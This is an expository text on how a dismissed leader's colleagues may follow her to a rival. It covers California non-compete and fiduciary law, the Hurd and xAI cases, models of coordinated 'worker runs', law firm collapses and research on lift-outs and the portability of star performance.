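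The Court of Appeal had already set a low threshold for when officers owe their company fiduciary duties, in *GAB Business Services, Inc. v. Lindsey & Newsom Claim Services, Inc.* (Sills, 2000). An officer owes them if he or she takes part in managing the company and has some discretion. GAB, an insurance claims business, accused one of its officers of arranging for 17 key employees to resign with him and join a competitor. According to HR Daily Advisor, he had told the competitor he would take its job only if all 17 could come too.

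These cases make it risky for a leader to prepare a credible threat. Marsh can tell her board that many of the engineers would follow her out, but the board may not believe her. She could make the threat more convincing by collecting promises from the engineers and terms from the competitor, but that would give the company a claim against her and perhaps against the competitor. A leader who is dismissed without warning has had no time to do this, so the company may have nothing to sue over.

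If Marsh's company is incorporated in Delaware, courts will generally apply Delaware law to her fiduciary duties as an officer, even though California's section 16600 determines whether her non-compete is valid.

### The month after dismissal

The board dismisses Marsh on Friday, and she joins the competitor the following Monday. Her duty of loyalty as an employee ends with the job, so the dismissal frees her to compete. If she is also a director, she should resign from the board before joining the competitor, because directors owe fiduciary duties too. Any non-compete in her employment contract is void, and she can sue if the company's lawyers threaten to enforce it.

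The company cannot get the same result by making her severance depend on staying out of the industry. Liu recalled a 1965 case, *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.*, in which a company stopped paying a retiree's pension because he joined a competitor. The California Supreme Court held that the term allowing this was void because it penalised him for taking a lawful job. An ordinary vesting schedule is different, because Marsh loses her unvested shares when her employment ends, whatever she does next.

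In the second week, Marsh phones her former engineers and offers them jobs. This is generally lawful if she has made no promise to refrain from recruiting them. Most American employees work at will, meaning that they or the employer can end the job at any time. Liu explained that a competitor may persuade such employees to leave, for instance by offering higher pay, unless it does something wrongful in itself, such as fraud. A standing offer to a company's whole staff is therefore lawful in principle.

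The answer is less certain if Marsh accepted a severance deal in which she promised not to recruit. Agliano (1985) considered such a deal in *Loral Corp. v. Moyes*. Robert Moyes had run an electronics business with about 100 employees. When he left in 1979, the company agreed to keep paying his salary for some months and to pay him a further $57,000 in instalments. In return, he promised to keep its secrets and not to raid its staff, but he remained free to work for a competitor. He became president of a competitor's microwave division and offered jobs to two key employees of his former company. Many others eventually left, and the company said recruiting replacements cost it more than $400,000.

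A trial judge ruled that the whole agreement was void under section 16600. The Court of Appeal reversed and held that the promise not to raid was valid on its face. Moyes could still compete, and his former colleagues could still contact him and apply for jobs. "All they lose is the option of being contacted by him first", Agliano wrote. The agreement resembles the bargain described earlier, in which a board pays a leader to leave quietly and not recruit the staff.

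Lawyers relied on the *Loral* decision for decades, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In 2018, another panel of the Court of Appeal cast doubt on it in *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services*. AMN supplied hospitals with temporary nurses, and its recruiters had promised not to solicit its staff for at least a year after leaving. The court held this promise void, according to Mondaq's *California Appellate Court Casts Doubt Upon Enforceability of Contracts Prohibiting Solicitation*. In a passage quoted in Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), the court also wrote that *Loral*'s reasonableness test "appears to conflict" with the *Edwards* decision.

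Courts could read the *AMN* decision in two ways. On the narrow reading, it applies only to people who recruit for a living, because a ban on soliciting AMN's nurses kept its former recruiters from doing their ordinary work. Marsh builds robots, so a similar ban would interfere much less with her work. On the broad reading, any promise not to recruit a former employer's staff is void after *Edwards*. But Edwards himself had not challenged the clause that stopped him from recruiting Andersen's staff, so the Supreme Court did not rule on it. Panels of the Court of Appeal do not bind one another, so a trial judge can choose either reading. A board that pays Marsh not to recruit may therefore be unable to enforce her promise. It can reduce the risk by paying in instalments and stopping if she breaks the promise, though a court that thought the promise void might order it to keep paying.

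In the third week, Marsh's former deputy, who still works for the old company, starts asking colleagues to join Marsh. This puts the deputy in breach. If Marsh or her new employer knowingly helps, the company can sue them for aiding the breach, as Guild sued its competitor. Marsh would be safer calling people herself or advertising the jobs publicly.

By the fourth week, Marsh is designing robots again. She can use her general skill and experience but not her old company's trade secrets. The California Court of Appeal applied that limit to former officers who had gone on to compete in *Diodes, Inc. v. Franzen*, and the limit holds even without a written agreement. In some states, the company could try to keep her out of such a similar job by arguing that she would inevitably disclose its secrets, but the same court rejected this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.*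 (2002). In that case, a sales executive who knew a lock maker's prices and marketing plans had left for a direct competitor. The court reasoned that blocking the move would give the employer a non-compete that the executive had never signed. A company in California therefore needs evidence that a former leader has misused its secrets or is threatening to.

A recent case suggests how hard it can be to bring such a claim against the new employer. In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away xAI's employees to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI had pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" but not to any misconduct by OpenAI, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff,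 Code* (2026).

The second version of the suit focused on one senior engineer. Lin dismissed it in June without allowing another attempt. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed them, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work did not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

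The engineer faced a separate suit from xAI and a criminal case. The lawyer Sarah Tishler explained in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) that if he stayed silent to protect himself in the criminal case, xAI could ask the civil court to hold his silence against him. A departing employee can therefore be in much more legal danger than the company that hires them. That danger may make staff more careful about what they take, but it gives those who take nothing little reason to stay.

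### Mark Hurd's move from HP to Oracle

Hewlett-Packard tested some of these limits in 2010, after its board forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, in August. Oracle announced on 6 September that Hurd had joined it as president, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *HP Severance Case Raises Governance Concerns* (2010). HP sued almost at once. It argued that he would inevitably reveal its trade secrets in the new job, as InternetNews' *HP Buries Hatchet With Oracle in Hurd Case* reported. The California court had rejected a similar theory in *Whyte* eight years earlier.

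The two companies settled on 20 September, two weeks after Oracle's announcement, so no court ruled on HP's argument. Hurd kept the Oracle job and promised to protect HP's confidential information. He also gave up 330,177 stock units tied to HP's performance and 15,853 tied to time served, according to City A.M.'s *HP and Oracle sign agreement over transfer of Mark Hurd*. The units had fallen with HP's share price, from about $16 million when he left to nearly $14 million at the settlement. The rest of his severance included more than $12 million in cash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HP drops suit seeking to block ex-CEO from joining Oracle* (2010).

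Hurd's pay at Oracle easily made up for the severance he gave back to HP. Oracle was to pay him a salary of $950,000, a bonus of up to $10 million in the first year and 10 million stock options, according to the Associated Press (2010). HP recovered some of its severance and got Hurd to promise again to keep its secrets, but it did not stop him from working for a competitor.

HP may have got more by settling its suit than a judge would have awarded. Hurd could have challenged, under *Muggill*, a term that cancelled his stock units because he had joined a competitor. The settlement avoided that question. Both companies also had reason to end the dispute quickly, because Oracle was HP's partner as well as its competitor. Their joint statement, reprinted in The Next Web's *HP And Oracle Settle Over The Hurd Fiasco* (2010), reaffirmed the partnership. A smaller company with less severance to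 withhold would have had less to bargain with.

### Where a board can hold a leader back

Most American states enforce a non-compete if its length and area are reasonable, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). No federal rule overrides these state laws, because the Federal Trade Commission's nationwide ban never took effect. The Commission can still challenge individual agreements it considers unfair.

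Minnesota banned new non-competes in 2023, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years. The main clause of California's rule, section 16600, was unchanged as of October 2026, according to Vaquill's *California Non-Compete Section 16600* (2026), and the state has added a statute on contracts that make workers pay if they leave.

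Suppose Marsh had signed a one-year non-compete when she was hired. Whether it bound her after a dismissal would depend heavily on where she worked.

| Place | Could the non-compete hold her? | What the board would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, unless it was part of a genuine sale of a business or a partnership agreement | Rely on trade secret law and her duties while in office |
| Minnesota | No, if she signed it on or after 1 July 2023 | The same |
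| Massachusetts | No, if the board dismissed her without cause | Pay her for a new promise when she leaves, with seven business days to change her mind |
| Florida | Yes, and for highly paid staff it could last up to four years | Follow the notice rules in the 2025 law |
| England | Yes, if it is no wider than the business reasonably needs | Dismiss her with the notice or pay that her contract requires |

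The 2018 Massachusetts rule is meant to prevent the unfairness of dismissing people and then keeping them from working. It is awkward for boards because a non-compete that would bind a leader who resigns doesn't protect the company if the board dismisses her without cause, which is when she may be angriest and most willing to compete.

British employers often rely on long notice periods. A senior executive's contract may require six or twelve months' notice from either side. The employer can tell the executive to stay at home on full pay during that time, which is known as *garden leave*. The executive is still an employee, so she owes the company loyalty and cannot work for a competitor. If she tries to, the company can ask a court for an injunction to stop her. In the meantime, her knowledge of prices and plans goes out of date, and her successor has time to get to know the customers and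 staff.

If Marsh worked in London with six months' notice and a one-year non-compete, she might spend six months on garden leave and then be barred from competing for another six, since many contracts deduct the leave from the non-compete. The company would pay her during the leave but usually not afterwards, so it has a reason to use garden leave only for people who could do real harm.

A British board that dismisses a leader without notice, and without a contractual right to pay her instead, may free her from her non-compete. In *General Billposting v. Atkinson* (1909), the House of Lords held that a manager whose company had dismissed him without the notice it owed him was no longer bound by his non-compete. In 2023, British ministers proposed limiting non-competes to three months but did not legislate. In November 2025, a new government published a paper on options for reform, which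 included limiting the length of non-competes and banning them outright.

### Whether states should enforce non-competes

In *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), Barnett and Sichelman defend the traditional reasonableness test for non-competes against bans like California's. They argue that employers invest more in training and research when employees cannot take the results straight to a competitor. Suppose training an engineer costs a company 10 and would bring it 15 if she stayed. If a competitor has a 40 per cent chance of hiring her first, the expected return is only 9, and the company will not pay for the training. A non-compete that cut the chance to 20 per cent would raise the expected return to 12 and make the training worthwhile.

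This argument includes only what the first employer earns. If the engineer moves to the competitor and is just as productive there, her training still produces 15, but the benefit goes to someone other than the company that paid for it. Her move may also bring together ideas that the two companies would never have combined on their own. The dispute is therefore about whether letting staff leave freely reduces companies' investment more than it increases invention.

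Silicon Valley is the best-known example cited in favor of letting workers change employers freely. In 1999, the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology firms along Route 128, outside Boston. He reasoned that engineers could leave to start companies and carry know-how between firms more easily in California than in Massachusetts. Barnett and Sichelman reply that differences in enforcement cannot explain why the two regions diverged. They also argue that the best-known statistical studies had not shown that non-competes reduce innovation.

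Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei tried to supply that evidence in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023). They used changes in state law, as the studies of dismissals did, and found that companies and inventors produced fewer patents after non-competes became easier to enforce. This is better evidence than a comparison of two regions that also differed in many other ways.

Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, however. A company that can no longer stop its engineers from leaving may patent ideas it would once have kept secret, which would raise the number of patents without any increase in invention. Johnson and his co-authors also found losses in measures of patent quality, which makes this explanation less likely to account for the whole result. Most of the changes they studied in how strictly states enforce non-competes were much smaller than a complete ban,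 so the results are a weaker guide to what would happen if another state copied California.

On balance, the evidence favours looser enforcement of non-competes for innovation, but looser enforcement can also weaken boards. When states made non-competes easier to enforce, the boards of companies there dismissed more chief executives. A state could treat leaders and staff differently by banning non-competes for most employees while allowing paid garden leave for a few senior executives. Engineers would then be free to move, and a company would have to pay its former leader for as long as it kept that leader out of the market.

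## Why staff leave together

California law leaves most of a dismissed leader's former colleagues free to follow, but each still has to decide whether to go. An engineer may be happy to stay or leave with her team but dread being the only one left behind. This is a *coordination problem*, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. It can lead to a *worker run*, a wave of departures in which each person leaves partly because others are leaving or seem likely to.

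### How a run starts

In *Worker Runs*, Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) modelled a company that hires a team for a project. The company promises each member pay that may depend on the project's success, and anyone who leaves early forfeits it. Partway through, the members learn something about the project's prospects that the company cannot write into a contract. Each then decides, at the same time as the others, whether to stay or take an outside option. The company cannot find equally good replacements, so every departure makes success less likely and reduces what the remaining members can expect to earn.

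Suppose two engineers will each get 100 if their project succeeds and nothing if it fails, and each could earn 50 elsewhere. Whether they stay depends on the news they receive.

| News about the project | Chance of success if both stay | Chance of success if one stays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 60% | Both stay |
| Bad | 70% | 30% | Both stay or both leave |
| Terrible | 40% | 10% | Both leave |

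After bad news, staying is worth 70 to each engineer if the other stays, but only 30 if the other leaves. They both stay if they trust each other to, but if each thinks the other will leave, they both leave for the 50, even though they would have been better off staying together. Hoffmann and Vladimirov call this failure a worker run.

The model doesn't include a chief executive, but a dismissal could have the same effect as bad news. Staff may doubt that the successor can do the job and wonder which colleagues will resign over the decision.

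A bank run works in a similar way. People with savings in a sound bank may rush to withdraw them because they expect others to do so, and the bank cannot repay everyone at once. Governments can insure deposits and banks can suspend withdrawals to limit runs, but Hoffmann and Vladimirov point out that companies have no obvious equivalent for keeping their staff.

Their main example is Credit Suisse. In 2021, the collapse of two financial firms, Archegos and Greensill Capital, hurt the Swiss bank's profits. Senior bankers who had nothing to do with either firm were reportedly furious, because their own divisions would otherwise have brought the bank a record quarter. Many left because "nobody wanted to be the last man standing". The bank's business declined, and in 2023 it suffered a run by depositors. The quoted remark fits the model well, but some bankers may have left because they expected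 smaller bonuses, regardless of what their colleagues did.

### What a standing offer changes

In Hoffmann and Vladimirov's model, the outside option is worth the same no matter how many colleagues leave. But the value of a job at a dismissed leader's start-up depends on how many people join, because the start-up may fail if too few do.

Suppose a worker gets 100 by staying if most colleagues stay, but 20 if most go. Joining an unfunded start-up pays 80 if most go and 10 if few do. If q is the chance that most stay, the worker should stay if

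20 + 80q > 80 − 70q

which means that q must be above 40 per cent. A worker who has no idea what the others will do, and puts the chance at 50 per cent, stays.

Now suppose an established rival guarantees everyone a job worth 95, whatever the others do. A worker should stay only if 20 + 80q is more than 95, so q must be above about 94 per cent. Even a worker who is 90 per cent sure that most colleagues will stay now leaves. Everyone would still earn more by staying together, 100 rather than 95, but each worker must be almost certain that most of the others will stay, and the others must be just as certain.

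A less generous offer has a smaller effect.

| Guaranteed pay at the rival | How likely it must be that most stay |
|---|---|
| 52 or less | More than 40% |
| 60 | More than 50% |
| 80 | More than 75% |
| 95 | More than 94% |
| 100 or more | No chance is high enough |

A worker who puts the chance at 40 per cent expects 52 from either staying or joining the start-up, so an offer of 52 or less changes nothing.

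*Owning What Can Quit* (2026) models a larger group, whose members dislike their owner's policy and could leave to found a successor organisation. The successor needs a minimum share of them to survive, and moving is harder for some than for others. Suppose the successor needs half the members, a fifth would leave even without it, and another three fifths would leave only if it survived. Then either four fifths leave and the successor survives, or a fifth leave individually and no successor forms. If an outside organisation guarantees in advance that the successor will survive, the four fifths leave whatever they expect the others to do.

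The paper therefore predicts near-total departures where an organisation has committed itself to the successor, and scattered resignations where no organisation has. The prediction is less clear for a company's staff. A standing offer removes the risk of leaving, but the value of staying still depends on how many colleagues remain. If the staff are confident enough that their colleagues will stay, they may all turn down a good offer.

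### Pay that keeps people, and how a rival can cancel it

A company can reduce the risk that staff leave together by making each person's pay depend less on who else stays. The simplest way is to promise a fixed sum, such as a bonus for staying a year. But a company in trouble may not have the cash, and it may pay many people more than it needed to.

Shares that vest over time can also help keep staff from leaving together. Hoffmann and Vladimirov describe a company with 100 shares that sets aside another 100 for its two workers, who will each receive 50 if they stay long enough. If both stay, each owns 50 of 200 shares, or 25 per cent. If one leaves and forfeits their shares, the other owns 50 of 150, or 33 per cent.

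Whether a larger share of the company makes up for the loss of a colleague depends on how far the company's value falls. If the company is worth 400 with both workers and 300 with one, and the remaining worker's share rises from a quarter to a third, that worker's stake is worth 100 either way. If the company's value falls to 200, the stake is worth only about 67.

The protection is also weaker when staff hold less of the company. In the example, the workers' unvested shares make up half the company. If they made up a tenth, the last worker's stake would grow by only about a ninth even if almost everyone else left. A mass departure could easily cut the company's value by much more than that.

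A company can also guarantee the pay of only some staff. In Hoffmann and Vladimirov's example, Alice and Bob each want $100,000 a year, but the company can be sure of having only $100,000 in total. If it pays both of them partly according to results, each will want extra pay for the risk that the other leaves. If it guarantees Alice the full $100,000, she will stay whatever Bob does, so Bob can accept pay that depends on results without worrying that she will leave. In 2021, Credit Suisse similarly offered retention bonuses to only some of its employees.

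Suppose an engineer earns a salary of 100 and has shares vesting next year. The shares will be worth 60 if most of her colleagues stay and 15 if most leave, even though her stake would be larger if they left. She therefore gets 160 or 115 by staying, so a rival that offers only a salary of 95 cannot attract her, whatever she expects her colleagues to do. A rival can remove much of this protection against departures by replacing the shares that people would lose by leaving.

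If the rival also gives her 60 to replace the shares, its offer is worth 155. She should now stay only if the chance that most colleagues will stay is above about 89 per cent, because the replacement, unlike her old shares, would not lose value in an exodus.

The company could respond with a bonus of just over 40 for staying, which would make staying worthwhile for her even if most colleagues left. It may not have to pay everyone, because if enough people get the bonus, the others can be confident that most will stay. They will then prefer the 160 they get by staying to the rival's 155. The rival may raise its offer, but replacing the shares of hundreds of people can be expensive, as Microsoft had to consider when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.

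### Partners who leave with their clients

Partners in American law firms have more reason than most employees to follow colleagues who leave. They own the firm and are paid a share of its profits, and professional rules bar it from binding them with non-competes. *Sharing Among the Human Capitalists* (Gilson, Mnookin and Pashigian, 1985) examines how partners split those profits. The split matters because a partner who brings in more than she is paid may earn more at another firm if her clients follow her. *Law Firms and Their Partners Revisited* describes how firms began to grow by hiring lawyers who brought their clients with them, and how entire practice groups often moved.

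In *Why Law Firms Collapse*, the law professor John Morley reviewed 37 collapses of large firms since 1988. Typically, a senior partner with valuable clients leaves, often after losing a power struggle, and takes a group of colleagues along. The firm's rent and debts stay the same, so the remaining partners earn less. Other partners with valuable clients can then do better elsewhere, and their departures reduce profits further.

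The chairman of Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison, a San Francisco law firm, left with 17 other attorneys after a struggle over the firm's leadership. Other departures followed, and the firm dissolved. Morley thinks the underlying problem was the firm's very rapid growth, so the chairman's departure may have started the run of departures without being its main cause.

Morley had data on partners' moves for 16 of the collapsed firms. On average, these firms lost about 11 per cent of their partners in their last six months and almost 16 per cent in their last twelve. These are probably underestimates, because the database records a move only when the partner appears at a new firm. Healthy firms with similar profits per partner showed no such surge. The figures show that partners left in a rush, but not that each departure caused the next, since they may all have been reacting to the same bad news.

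Slater and Gordon, a law firm in Australia and Britain, is a useful comparison because outside investors owned it. It became insolvent after a disastrous acquisition but kept paying its lawyers their salaries and bonuses for about two years while it renegotiated its debts. It survived, and Morley knows of no other large law firm that has survived a long insolvency. This is only one firm, and it may have been unusual in other ways, but its survival fits the idea that people are less likely to leave when their pay does not depend on whether their colleagues stay.

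American bankruptcy law gives partners another reason to leave early. Creditors can reclaim profits that a firm paid its partners while it was insolvent. If a firm becomes insolvent a year before it files for bankruptcy, a partner who stays to the end may have to return a whole year's pay, while one who leaves ten months before the filing may have to return only two months' pay. Salaried staff do not face this risk, and Morley found that few of them left on their own before the end.

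A run also requires that partners have somewhere better to go. When a slump hurts every firm equally, they have little reason to move. Jenkens & Gilchrist, a Dallas law firm, faced a settlement of more than $81 million after three partners sold fraudulent tax shelters. Morley argues that the firm could have afforded the settlement if its partners had stayed, but they could earn more at firms without such a bill. The firm shrank from 600 lawyers to 281 over five years and then dissolved.

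Staff at technology companies fall between salaried lawyers and law firm partners in how much a colleague's departure can hurt them financially. A departure doesn't affect their salaries, but it can lower the value of their shares, so staff are more likely to leave together where shares make up much of their pay.

### Loyalty, fear and peer pressure

People may also leave together because they share a loyalty or a grievance. Staff joined the 2014 Market Basket walkout to get their chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, back, not to find better jobs. *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015) describes employees who went six weeks without work or pay for his return. The day after the company fired eight managers who had led the protests, about 5,000 workers protested, according to OnLabor's *A Backgrounder*.

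Employees' loyalty to Demoulas is hard to separate from self-interest. The company paid its workers well under him, while the relatives who took control wanted to take more cash out of the business, according to Fortune's *What the Market Basket Deal Says About American Workers* (2014). Even employees with no personal loyalty to him could therefore have wanted him back.

Colleagues also influence one another in ordinary times. Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite research on more than 10 million workers, which found that after one person resigned, teammates were 9 per cent more likely to resign. Scientific American's *Is Quitting Contagious?* describes one way this can happen. When leaving seems normal, people talk about it more openly, compare themselves with colleagues and start looking for jobs because they think the others are looking too. But colleagues who share a bad manager may also resign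 around the same time without influencing one another.

This kind of contagion usually begins about 45 days after the first resignation and peaks at about 70 days, according to figures from the workforce-analytics company Visier reported by HR Dive. Part of the delay may be the time it takes to find another job. Staff with a standing offer don't have to search, so the same influence could work within days.

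A dismissal may be less contagious than a resignation. Researchers examined the records of roughly a million employees at a large retailer, according to UBC Magazine's *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits*. They found that layoffs led to the most further departures, followed by resignations, as LSE Business Review reported, which puts individual dismissals last. However, most of those dismissals would have involved shop workers, and a chief executive's dismissal can affect everyone's pay and projects. Feelings about the boss matter too. A study of 201 car salespeople found that quitting depended on both who else left and the employee's relationship with their manager, according to The Conversation's *Is quitting contagious?*

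Loyalty to a dismissed leader can also lead people who do not share it to leave. Suppose two engineers on a team of ten are devoted to the leader and will leave regardless. Three more will leave if at least two others do, because the project would then be in trouble. The last five will leave only if at least five others do. All ten leave, although only two acted out of loyalty. If one of those two decided to stay, only the other would leave.

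When staff threaten to follow a dismissed leader, the board needs to know who is loyal to the leader and who is only afraid of being left behind. It might keep those who are afraid by guaranteeing their pay or persuading them that their colleagues will stay. Neither is likely to satisfy the loyal staff, who want the leader back.

### What a signed letter does

Staff who might leave together need to know what the others intend, and asking around is slow and risky. A public letter shows everyone at once how many colleagues say they will go, and the signers know that the others have seen the same list. When the signers threaten to resign only if the board refuses their demands, nobody has to resign first.

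Nilsen reported in *Market Basket Managers* that managers and assistant managers at 68 of Market Basket's 71 stores signed a petition threatening to resign immediately unless the company restored Demoulas "with full authority". A manager who might have hesitated to resign alone could see that managers at almost every store had signed.

How much a letter changes expectations depends on whether people believe the signatures. Return to the worker who will join the unfunded start-up unless the chance that most colleagues will stay is above 40 per cent. She first puts that chance at 60 per cent, and then most of the staff sign a letter threatening to leave. Suppose she thinks such a letter would appear 90 per cent of the time if most people really meant to go, and 30 per cent of the time if most meant to stay. Her estimate that most will stay falls to

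(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 33%

so she leaves. If she thinks people would sign almost as readily without meaning it, and replaces the 30 per cent with 80 per cent, her estimate falls only to 57 per cent and she stays.

Staff may sign a letter threatening to leave without meaning to do so. They may hope the threat alone will change the board's mind, or want to avoid an awkward conversation with colleagues. Those who expect the leader to return may not want their names to be missing. A long list of names is therefore weaker evidence that many will leave than it seems, though directors may not want to test the threat.

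*Owning What Can Quit* treats a letter signed by most of a group as similar in purpose to a guaranteed successor. But a letter doesn't provide wages. In the start-up example, even a worker certain that most colleagues will go can expect only 80, compared with 95 from the rival. A letter is more credible when the signers already have jobs to go to, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

The same method can help a company keep its staff. In 2014, the chairman of the law firm Patton Boggs asked each remaining partner to commit to staying, and about 90 per cent agreed, according to Morley. The promises were unwritten and unenforceable, but almost all the partners stayed long enough for the firm to merge with another.

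## How whole teams are hired away and how well they perform afterwards

When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, the head of its share-trading business, Arthur Kirsch, chose 70 of its professionals and took them to County NatWest Securities, the American arm of a British bank that was trying to grow. Most of the stars left within two years because they could not rebuild the business they had run at Drexel. Kirsch resigned in December 1992, and County NatWest gave up its plan to grow, according to *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004).

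A leader can therefore take a large team to a rival without helping the rival much. A board that fears this has to estimate its own loss separately from the rival's gain, because the two can be very different.

### From first approach to settled team

Groysberg and Abrahams (2006) report in *Lift Outs* that lift-outs are common in law, advertising, investment banking, consulting and medicine. They studied more than 40 high-profile moves and interviewed team leaders in several industries and countries. They concluded that a successful lift-out goes through four interdependent stages.

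1. **Courtship.** The hiring company and the team's leader decide whether the move is a good idea and agree on goals and strategy. The leader also asks the rest of the team whether they are interested. The head of a nine-person bond-trading desk might negotiate how much money the desk can put at risk, and learn that two of the nine will not move.
2. **Integration of the leader.** The leader gets to know the new company's top management. What matters most, Groysberg and Abrahams concluded, is that the team can reach senior executives. Otherwise the desk might wait months for approvals that once took a phone call.
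3. **Operational integration.** The team starts work, ideally with the same or similar clients and suppliers as before.
4. **Cultural integration.** The team's members prove their value again and win the trust of their new colleagues, who may not care what they achieved elsewhere.

A dismissed leader has to negotiate the team's move to a rival from outside the company, perhaps in a few days. The rival may have to promise jobs before anyone has agreed on what the team will do or who will approve its budget. Speed makes the threat to take staff more convincing to the board, but may also make the move more likely to fail.

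A company that hires a whole team avoids some of the guesswork of recruitment. Finkelstein (2017), in *Why Companies Should Hire Teams, Not Individuals*, points out that job interviews predict performance poorly, whereas a team has a record of sales made or customers won. Its members have already learned to settle their disagreements, so they can contribute sooner than strangers could. They are also less likely than people hired individually to give up their own way of working to fit in, which is useful to a company that wants new ideas.

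The most valuable teams can demand most of what they earn for a new employer. If a team brings in 100 and keeps 80, the hiring firm has only 20 left for its offices and support staff. In *A Home Fit For Heroes?*, Maister (2007) drew on years of consulting for professional firms and compared the leaders of such teams to medieval warlords. Most of these leaders wanted as much autonomy as possible and a very high share of the money they brought in. Firms often looked for younger people whose seniors were blocking their promotion, because those people were the easiest to tempt away.

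High pay contributed to the failure of Prudential Securities' 1987 plan to become one of America's top investment banks within about four years. The firm hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months, offering the best pay on Wall Street without tying it to performance. By 1988 it had run up losses, stopped recruiting analysts and fired a quarter of the stars. Barclays' investment bank hired 40 analysts and salespeople from Drexel in 1990. Less than a year later, it asked the head of the division to step down because of losses, and his successor asked many of the recruits to leave.

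New arrivals can also harm existing staff. Groysberg and colleagues found that existing employees resented newcomers' pay and sometimes withheld information from them. Research by Ferraro and Prato, described in IESE Insight, suggests that a newly hired star can draw resources away from lower-status colleagues, whose work then suffers. A rival that hires a dismissed leader's whole team may therefore have to spend money calming its own staff.

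### How many people follow a manager

Famous lift-outs are a poor guide to how many people usually follow a departing manager, because few people write about a manager who leaves alone. Chen, Dal-Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Poaching, Raids, and Managerial Compensation*, avoided this problem by using government records of every formal employment contract in Brazil. They found 5,722 cases in the 2010s of a manager moving directly into a management job at another firm. They included only firms with about 50 employees or more and managers who had spent at least a year at the old firm.

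For each move, the researchers listed the people who had worked at the manager's old firm a year earlier and checked which of them later joined the manager's new employer. On average, a manager brought about two workers along immediately and at least one more within the next few months. Only about half of the managers, 2,864, brought anybody, so the average among those who did was higher.

Some of these workers might have moved anyway, since firms in the same industry often hire from one another. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a random sample of moves by ordinary workers. Coworkers followed them too, but in much smaller numbers and slightly later. A general flow of staff between the firms is thus a less likely explanation for the jump in moves that accompanied a manager's move.

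Chen and colleagues argue that companies hire managers partly for what they know about their staff. A rival can see a worker's job title, but her manager knows how good she is. Her employer may bid more to keep the manager because it fears losing its best workers next. In Chen and colleagues' model, the rival therefore pays for a good worker twice, first through the manager's salary and then through the worker's wage. Judson Glen gave Matthew Bender this kind of information on cards listing editors and their salaries.

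Pay in the Brazilian data fits the argument. Managers earned more in their new jobs when the workers who followed them were of higher ability, which Chen and colleagues estimated from earlier wages. Bringing more workers did not in itself raise a manager's pay, and was associated with lower pay unless those workers were of high ability. Workers who followed managers also ranked above the new employer's other recruits. This pattern would be less likely if managers had simply been finding jobs for their friends. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe why firms made these hires.

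A dismissed leader keeps this knowledge, at least until it goes out of date. But these managers had not been dismissed before a rival hired them. The Brazilian averages could be too high for dismissed leaders, who may have damaged reputations or spend months without a job. They could also be too low, because a dismissal could make staff angry enough to follow a leader they would not have followed to a better-paid job.

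The main results are also a poor guide to chief executives, because they concern middle managers. When Chen and colleagues looked at directors, far fewer workers followed, and the pattern was close to that for ordinary workers. They suggest that directors know the managers who report to them better than they know the workers below. A chief executive might still draw many people away through those managers. If five managers followed and each brought three people, the company would lose 20 people in addition to its leader.

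The study may also miss the largest departures, because Chen and colleagues used only moves at least 25 months apart to keep one manager's followers separate from another's. This could exclude a company that lost several managers in the same month. The median firm that lost a manager had 328 employees, so the three followers in a typical departure were less than 1 per cent of its staff.

### How much performance survives a move

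*Portability* is how much of a person's or team's performance survives a move to another organisation. The best-known evidence comes from Wall Street analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. Groysberg and colleagues followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They counted an analyst as a star if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked them among the best in their industry in any of those years.

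Of the analysts who changed banks, 46 per cent did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20 per cent on average and had not recovered five years later. This happened even though most analysts worked around New York and usually covered the same industry for the same clients after moving. Yet 85 per cent of the people interviewed on Wall Street said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

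*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that how far star analysts' performance fell after they changed employers depended on which firm they joined and whether they moved alone.

| Move | Change in the analyst's performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker resources | One of the largest falls |
| Without colleagues | One of the largest falls |
| To a bank with similar resources | A fall that lasted two years |
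| To a bank with better resources | No significant fall |
| With colleagues | No significant fall |

An analyst relies on the bank's assistants, data and salespeople. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in less than an hour. An analyst who brings along the assistant and the salespeople loses less. This strengthens a leader's threat to take a team, because the team may be worth much more to a rival than the leader alone.

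However, analysts who could persuade colleagues to come with them may have been better or more popular than those who moved alone, and banks that hired whole groups may have given them more money. The rankings came from votes by institutional investors, so a bank with a good sales force could help its analysts win votes. Since people at the top of a ranking tend to slip, some of the movers' fall in the rankings might have happened even if they had stayed. Comparing movers with analysts who stayed reduces this last problem, but does not remove it if analysts tend to move at their peak.

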